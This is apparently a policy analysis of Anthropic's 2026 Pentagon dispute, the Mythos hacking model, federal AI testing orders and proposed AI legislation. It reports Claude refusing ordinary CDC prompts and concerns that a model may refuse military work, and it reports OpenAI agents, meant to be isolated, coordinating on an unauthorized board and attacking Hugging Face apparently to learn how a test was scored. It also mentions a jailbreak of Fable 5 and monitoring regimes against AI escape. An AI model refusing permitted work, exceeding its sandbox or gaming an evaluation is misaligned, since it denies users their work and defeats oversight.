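| Outcome | Judgment for Anthropic, August 2026 | Judgment for the Pentagon, September 2026 |

Much of the disagreement is over what "subvert" and "manipulate" mean. Lin held that Section 3252 is about covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Judge Gregory Katsas held in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under Section 4713. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulating the product's design, regardless of motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions and "no quarrel"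 with Lin's conclusions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts, it should cover only similarly deceptive or subversive conduct. Otherwise the Pentagon could make any contractor choose between accepting its demands and becoming a national security threat. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that, under the majority's reading, a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay could count as a supply chain risk, because it might deny the government access. Henderson's reading seems better, because Congress would have had little reason to mention malice if a supplier's ordinary design choices were enough.

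The judges also disagreed about the Constitution, so the two laws explain only part of the split. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In a memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk had increased as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit found that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The majority pointed out that the Pentagon had done business with the company through years of public advocacy for AI safety. Lin also held that due process required giving Anthropic a chance to respond before the government acted, while the appeals court thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough.

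Other labs should probably worry more about the D.C. Circuit's account. If the government was retaliating for public criticism, a lab might avoid the same treatment by negotiating quietly. But if refusing an essential term is enough, any supplier that holds to a safety limit is at risk, even if it negotiates quietly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. Foretek (2026) reports that the government opposed the request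 on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case. In three major cases since 2018, the court has reversed rulings favouring the executive branch.

### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's terms deserves more sympathy than the methods it used. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no vote on Anthropic's usage policy. If a company can decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, it has a power that democracies usually reserve for elected governments. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.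 He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do.

Anthropic could reply that "lawful" is too low a standard when the law has not caught up with AI. That seems right for purchased data. But a clause in one company's contract is a poor substitute for a statute, because it binds the government only while the government uses that company's model.

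Officials pointed to three episodes as reasons for doubting Claude's reliability:

- In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.
- An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.
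- At a meeting in December 2025, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits.

None of these comes close to sabotage, but the phone call is a reasonable concern, because an exception that depends on reaching a company's executives may be useless in an emergency, even if they would always say yes.

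Limits trained into a model raise a harder problem than limits in a contract. In a crisis, a commander can break a contract and settle the legal dispute later, but a model may refuse to do the job. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". Anthropic had good answers about the models already in use. It could not alter them after delivery, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each version before approving it. But tests can miss rare behaviour, and Anthropic cannot easily dismiss the Pentagon's doubts about reliability when it has itself argued that models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

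But the same worry applies to every lab's models. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. OpenAI also kept full control of its safety filters, and because its deployment runs in the cloud, it can update them during use. If the worry was that a supplier might interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement allows more opportunity for that than Claude Gov did.

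The Pentagon therefore had good reasons to choose another supplier, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. It had a weaker case for also removing Claude from the work contractors do for it, though the D.C. Circuit accepted that a "clean break" would avoid the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic had no such justification, and the government conceded in court that no statute allowed it.

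### How much the Pentagon needed Claude

Hegseth's praise for Claude and his threat to compel its supply suggest that he wanted to keep it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin took the email as evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic was a threat. It also suggests that the Pentagon still wanted the model, but it does not show which side had moved on the two limits.

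The time allowed for removal is a weaker sign of dependence. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. The Pentagon would not have needed six months if it could do without Claude immediately, but any software built into secure systems takes time to replace, and vetting Anthropic alone had taken 18 months. The Pentagon would probably have allowed a similar period for removing an equally embedded model from a near-frontier lab. The delay also gave Anthropic little bargaining power, because the company had already promised to keep Claude available during a transition.

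The government's interest in Mythos, the hacking model, is more closely connected to Anthropic's being at the frontier. By mid-April, Anthropic's leaders were discussing collaboration on it with the White House. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, by that month. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which had called Anthropic an unacceptable risk in March.

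There is also plenty of evidence that the government could replace Claude. OpenAI signed on the day of the deadline. Within days, several civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management, cut off access to Claude. One of Anthropic's partners moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model. Most importantly, the Pentagon never publicly accepted Anthropic's two limits in return for keeping Claude, or later for using Mythos. In terms of the bargaining example, Claude was better than the alternatives, but the alternatives were good enough for the Pentagon to walk away.

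The Pentagon's refusal to accept the two limits counts against the leverage claim, although this is only one case and an unusual one. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and a less politically hostile administration might have settled. The White House's renewed interest in the company after Mythos suggests that a large lead in one capability can get officials to listen to a lab. Getting a military customer to accept binding limits is much harder, and Anthropic could not do it even with a model that the Secretary of War called exquisite.

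### What Anthropic kept and lost

Anthropic never agreed to sell Claude to the Pentagon without its two limits. Its refusal was a costly signal, since the company told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic also kept the right to sell to civilian agencies, and Lin's judgment protects it from Hegseth's wider boycott. Defence contractors can still use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon.

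Anthropic lost its place as a supplier to the Pentagon, both directly and through contractors. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised contractors to treat the Section 4713 restrictions as still in force. Some contractors may stop using Claude altogether, because it is hard to prove that a tool used across a company played no part in its defence work. But the exclusion was still incomplete in October, when Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not posted the formal order needed to apply it broadly.

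Anthropic got neither limit into a new Pentagon contract and won no exception to the "any lawful use" policy. The clearest new restriction to come out of the dispute, the ban on surveillance with purchased data, is in OpenAI's contract.

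## Whether the Mythos model moved federal policy on testing

The Pentagon could stop using Claude because other companies would sell it a similar model. But even when officials have other suppliers, the first lab to build a dangerous model can demonstrate it to them, which may persuade people who ignored years of forecasts.

For example, suppose an official expects AI hacking to do 100 units of harm if the danger is real, and expects new rules to do 30 units of harm by delaying products and angering companies. If forecasts have persuaded her that the danger is 20% likely to be real, the expected harm from hacking is 20 units, so she does nothing. If a demonstration then raises her estimate to 80%, the expected harm is 80 units, so she acts. A second lab's demonstration might raise her estimate to 90%, but she has already decided. Being first therefore matters a great deal, though perhaps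 not for long, because the second lab's model would also have persuaded her if she had seen it first.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), only the most skilled humans were better than Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

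Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries.

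Before the launch, Anthropic briefed two federal bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. Anthropic did not fully control the timing, because it had accidentally leaked a draft announcement two weeks earlier. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, suggested that Glasswing could be called an example of the company's founding thesis, since a safety-focused lab had encountered a dangerous capability first and was leading the response. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that the world had about six months before models anyone can download became as good at finding bugs.

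### How large the advance was

In June, the research organization Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

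Those intervals overlap, and some observers thought the two models were equally good. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber, the security version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was just as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI found that the models had looked equal because some testers used an early version of Mythos that really was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the older benchmarks were too easy to separate the stronger version of Mythos from GPT-5.5. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a large gap.

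Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had Mythos attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But nobody was defending the network, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

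The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Glasswing paid for a very large search, and Epoch AI could not tell how many of these flaws an older model would have found with the same budget. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was more advanced than earlier tools.

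Mythos may have made flaws easier to find, even where it did not find new kinds. One user quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that, even with a weaker prompt, Mythos found more than earlier models did, so its operator needed less skill. Epoch AI concluded that the advance was more than hype, because Mythos was clearly much better at exploiting flaws, though its improvement at finding them was uncertain. The advance was enough to give officials a new concern.

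### From deregulation to a testing order

The Trump administration began by removing federal checks on AI. In January 2025 it rescinded President Biden's main AI order and, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, dropped a plan for the Commerce Department to collect companies' safety test results. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

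Voluntary testing continued, though. CAISI had had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and in early May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The new agreements came during the alarm over Mythos, but they also fulfilled a pledge the administration had made in July 2025.

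The administration did not at first respond to Mythos by increasing testing. In April, Platformer could not tell whether the government had accepted Anthropic's offer to help it evaluate the model, and on 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Glasswing. In May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release. *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (Alberto, 2026) reports that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plan.

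*The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes the draft order as a voluntary scheme in which developers would share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, with no penalties or licences. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May. David Sacks, who had recently left as White House AI czar, called hours before the signing to object, and Trump cancelled the ceremony. Trump said the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. On 29 May, Lee judged that federal AI safety regulation was on "indefinite hold".

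Trump signed the order four days later, with the voluntary review period cut from 90 days to 30 and little else changed. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the two versions nearly identical, as did Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump who thought the order was a mistake. Ball was surprised that Trump had accepted so small a concession, and called it a significant loss for Sacks's side. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks and others in the industry had lobbied against the draft. Sacks presented the outcome as a victory, calling the shorter period "a game changer" because labs could comply without delaying their releases.

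### What the order does

Most of the duties in the order fall on federal agencies. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave them 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

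- ask the government whether a model it is building is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

The order separately directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory licence or approval for developing or releasing a model. The order gives nobody the power to stop a model's release, even if the NSA finds the model extremely dangerous.

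The policy analyst Neil Chilson noticed that the order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for the government's advice on partners, so a review could last longer than 30 days. Participation may also be less voluntary than it looks. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, a post by thezvi that reprints Chilson's and Ball's comments, argues that any lab with a relevant model would in practice have to take part, partly because it wants federal business.

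### The unpublished framework

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that a White House official had confirmed the framework was final but gave no details. The framework was still secret on 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. But OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

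Keeping the framework secret favours the companies that have seen it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that these were mostly large firms and that the White House had left most open-source developers out of its preview. A coalition of groups from left and right asked for the framework to be published, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. The government sent Protect Democracy 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of interest blacked out. In early December there was still no sign that the White House had published the framework.

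By then the administration was putting more effort into the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed on 29 September. The Accord relies on companies to arrange their own checks. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding".

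Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reported in November that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now renamed to include "superintelligence", had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings. Officials had also recently asked it to report informally to a White House office, which critics feared would let politics influence its results.

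### Whether Mythos caused the change

The order's timing and content fit the idea that Anthropic's disclosure influenced officials. Trump signed it eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and its tests for frontier models cover only hacking. The order does not mention biological weapons, although AI companies had warned about them for years too.

The best evidence from anyone close to the decision comes from Sacks, who wrote that people in his discussions with the White House had agreed that the order should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities (eg Mythos)". He had little reason to credit Anthropic, whose safety advocacy he had dismissed in October 2025 as fearmongering designed to capture regulators. His remark shows that Mythos defined what the White House wanted to test, but not that the White House would have done nothing without it. Cameron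 (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, likewise wrote that Mythos inspired the May draft only "in part".

Sacks's departure is one rival explanation, and the New York Times listed it among the reasons for the change. His leaving probably made a draft easier to write, but he still had enough influence to stop the signing with a phone call, so the order succeeded despite his opposition. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* credits the tougher approach partly to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose leading role fits the Mythos explanation well.

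Public opinion explains the order less well. Americans of both parties had become more worried about AI's effects on jobs, privacy and mental health, which may have made some kind of action politically attractive. But the order addressed none of these worries, and an order meant to please those voters would presumably have addressed at least one.

The ideas in the order were not new either. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called it a rehash of Biden's 2023 order, bipartisan bills and three years of proposals from the Senate Intelligence Committee. This suggests that Mythos made officials more willing to act on ideas that others had already worked out. It fits the example of the official who had heard the forecasts but needed a demonstration.

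The most serious rival explanation is that another lab's model would have had the same effect a little later. Evidence on when that might have happened points to very different dates.

| Evidence | When officials might have met a similar capability without Mythos |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, close to Mythos on some tests | By mid-May 2026, but OpenAI released it normally |
| The White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 | June 2026 |
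| Stamos's estimate for freely downloadable models, for finding bugs only | About October 2026 |
| Epoch AI's trend for exploit development | About November 2026 (range July 2026 to May 2027) |
| Anthropic's forecast that many other companies would have such models | December 2026 to June 2027 |

The request about GPT-5.6 suggests that the order would have come only slightly later without Mythos. But Mythos had already made officials worry about new models, and they might not have made the request otherwise. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face in July, which would have put AI hacking on the White House's agenda regardless of what Anthropic did. A reasonable guess is that Mythos brought the order forward by two to seven months. That is a useful gain when companies release new models every few weeks, but a much smaller one than creating a testing policy that would otherwise not have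 existed.

### Whether it had to be Anthropic

A lab less concerned with safety might have handled Mythos differently. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 as an ordinary product, and no cybersecurity disaster followed. But GPT-5.5 was less capable, so its release does not show what OpenAI would have done with Mythos. OpenAI would probably have let the government test such a model under its agreement with CAISI, and might then have sold it with a few safeguards and a technical report. Anthropic kept Mythos off the market for two months, at some commercial cost, which made its warning harder to dismiss.

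Government testers could have measured the danger themselves. The British institute did so once it had access, and CAISI often receives models with their safeguards reduced or removed. But testers can only examine what a developer has built and agreed to hand over. They had also been reporting rapid progress for some time without much effect on the White House, and their reports apparently persuaded fewer people than the company's refusal to sell Mythos. The British institute has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, and in the two years before Mythos it saw them go from barely completing beginner tasks to solving expert ones.

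That refusal was also excellent publicity. Alberto points out that restricting a model and publicizing it are separate choices, and that by doing both, Anthropic could look responsible to the government and far ahead of its rivals to investors. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model announcements as advertising and view them with significant scepticism even when the facts are right.

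Alberto is right that Anthropic chose the publicity, since it could have briefed officials and software companies privately. But the leak had already made full secrecy impossible, and a public warning reached many defenders who were not Glasswing partners. The government also did not have to rely on the announcement, because the NSA was reportedly using Mythos by April and the British results were public. Marketing may have exaggerated the advance in finding flaws, but independent tests support the claimed advance in exploiting them, which most changes what an attacker can do.

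Mythos is better evidence for the value of being at the frontier than California's SB 53, because a near-frontier lab would have had no such model to disclose, while a trailing lab could have endorsed SB 53 just as credibly. But Anthropic's influence came from persuasion. The White House ignored most of its advice on what to do next and lost nothing by doing so.

### The power to block a release

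On 10 June, eight days after Trump signed the order, Amodei published an essay that used Mythos as its main example of a threat to national security. Anthropic (2026), a policy framework released with the essay, called for mandatory independent evaluation of the most capable models and a legal way to block or deter the release of dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described these proposals as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Trump's order was voluntary, covered one of the four dangers Anthropic had listed, and expressly avoided creating a power to approve releases.

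Two days later the government used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to forbid any foreign national from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees, so the company had to switch both models off for everyone. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards.

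Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration the company reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The letter it had received gave no details of the security concern.

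The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Indian Express, 2026) quotes the terms from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models. These promises gave the government a larger role in Anthropic's releases than the order had given it in any company's releases, but without the public rules or court review that Anthropic wanted.

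Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the ban and wrote that one reaps what one sows. If other labs also conclude that public warnings can lead to bans, they may be less open about the next dangerous capability. But OpenAI had raised no comparable alarm about GPT-5.6, and the White House still asked it to restrict that model to approved partners, so keeping quiet might not have protected Anthropic either.

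## The push for federal rules and the charge of regulatory capture

Mythos probably hastened a voluntary testing order, but Anthropic wanted binding law, which only Congress can pass. The company set out its proposals in June, September and November 2026, asking for more each time. In between, it privately circulated a less demanding draft bill. By December it had a voluntary accord but no statute, and critics from opposite camps had accused it of writing rules to suit itself.

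### Three public requests

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic published in June, would cover developers that build models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator.

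Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. He said Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency because nobody knew enough about the dangers to write stricter rules well. He thought Mythos had changed that. He added that future systems might be more like nuclear material than aircraft, which would call for harsher measures.

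The framework left open how the government would block a dangerous model. An agency might impose penalties itself or have to ask a court. Anthropic was more definite about when federal law should override state law, which is called preemption. It said Congress should do this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and only on the specific matters those rules covered.

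Others had already proposed federal rules when Anthropic published its framework. OpenAI had released its own eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan set out preemption in far more detail than methods for measuring danger. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a House draft of 4 June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

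In September Amodei called for pacing AI development in three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of ability. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

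The 30 November essay turned these ideas into principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that, under the plan, companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. The article describes the plan as more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version of the wait and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

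Few people outside the company welcomed the plan. Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception" in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, thought the plan was too weak and promoted the bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had written to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

### The White House Accord

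Rival chief executives responded more favorably to the September call than the president did. Sam Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, and Elon Musk supported a slowdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* reports that OpenAI had discussed a pause with companies including Anthropic and Google. But Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told President Trump in a phone call on a conference stage that there had been too much alarm about AI. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China.

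On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

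1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on them.

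The Accord has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or standard testing method, so each company can choose its own. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Reuters reports that at a follow-up meeting in December, the signatories committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

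The Accord omits most of the measures Anthropic requested that would constrain an uncooperative company. Its four layers do not require a company to publish its risks, give evaluators the same access as employees, or slow down, and they do not give the government power to block a model. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes the commitments as going little further than those the companies had already made.

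The companies' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards could matter more, because it might help with the coordination Amodei wanted. He had said that talks about the pace of development could break antitrust (competition) law and that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The Accord might make federal officials less likely to object to such meetings, but a statement by the president cannot change antitrust law or stop private plaintiffs from suing.

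### Why Trump signed

Amodei's essay was only one of several events that might explain the Accord. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them.

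The damage was small, but Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He said he had changed his mind about pacing because of the attack and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The attack therefore helped prompt both Anthropic's request and the government's response, so the attack and the request should not count as independent causes of that response.

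Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, added to the pressure when he resigned publicly on 8 September and called for a pause so that AI systems would not escape their makers' control. People listened partly because he worked at a frontier lab, but this influence belonged to an employee, who used it to oppose the company's strategy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over similar worries and advised Coxon before Coxon resigned, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk of caution was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for action.

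Elections were also five weeks away. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who favoured stricter limits on AI. Eastland links Trump's change of tone to the elections, the hacks by OpenAI's agents and the warnings from former employees.

The Accord's wording helps separate these causes. The promise to stop models from hacking closely follows the summer's accidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that three signatories had disclosed such incidents, including four involving Anthropic's Claude models. The support for outside evaluators seems to result more from the companies' proposals. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement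 whose supporters often favour slowing AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised that month to admit evaluators, which probably made the idea easier for Trump to accept.

So Anthropic probably influenced what the Accord contained more than whether Trump signed one. The case that it needed the best models to do this is weaker, because Meta and xAI signed the same document on the same terms with models that trailed the leaders'.

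### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The document does not name Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but the company confirmed that it was circulating the draft (The News International, 2026, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The 37-page draft was plainly unfinished, with an empty findings section and three possible titles. A note on every page dates the last edit to 29 September, the day Trump signed the Accord.

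Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. The table also includes Anthropic's June framework.

| | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Evaluators | Qualified; government sets standards and explores licensing | Subject to federal standards and licensing | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
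| Blocking a model | Options range from agency orders to lawsuits | Stronger emergency power than in Anthropic's draft | Only a court can do it, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of coverage, and possibly wider rulemaking | Strong rulemaking power | Almost none without a new act of Congress |
| State laws | Override only in return for a very strong federal law | Override on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Override on the same three subjects, and a bar on states suspending models |

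An evaluator who found an imminent danger in a model would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. To block the model, the department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, D.C., to suspend it, at first for 45 days. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that no other federal agency could halt a model on its own.

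Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

The word "imminent" could be as large an obstacle as the damage threshold. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage within the next year. The expected damage is $5 billion, five times the threshold. A judge could still refuse to act because a 5% risk spread over a year is not obviously imminent, which makes imminence a poor test for irreversible harm.

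The draft's preemption of state law drew as much anger. The draft would have replaced most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and Calvin argued that it would also have removed state courts' general power to stop a dangerous model. He concluded that the public would be less protected than under existing law. That conclusion depends on how often state courts would use that power, but Mowshowitz notes that eight states suing OpenAI have already asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

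Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, argued that by Anthropic's own reasoning, the draft should not have preempted any state law. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should not override state law without a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft was weaker than the framework and, on some points such as reporting deadlines, weaker than state law.

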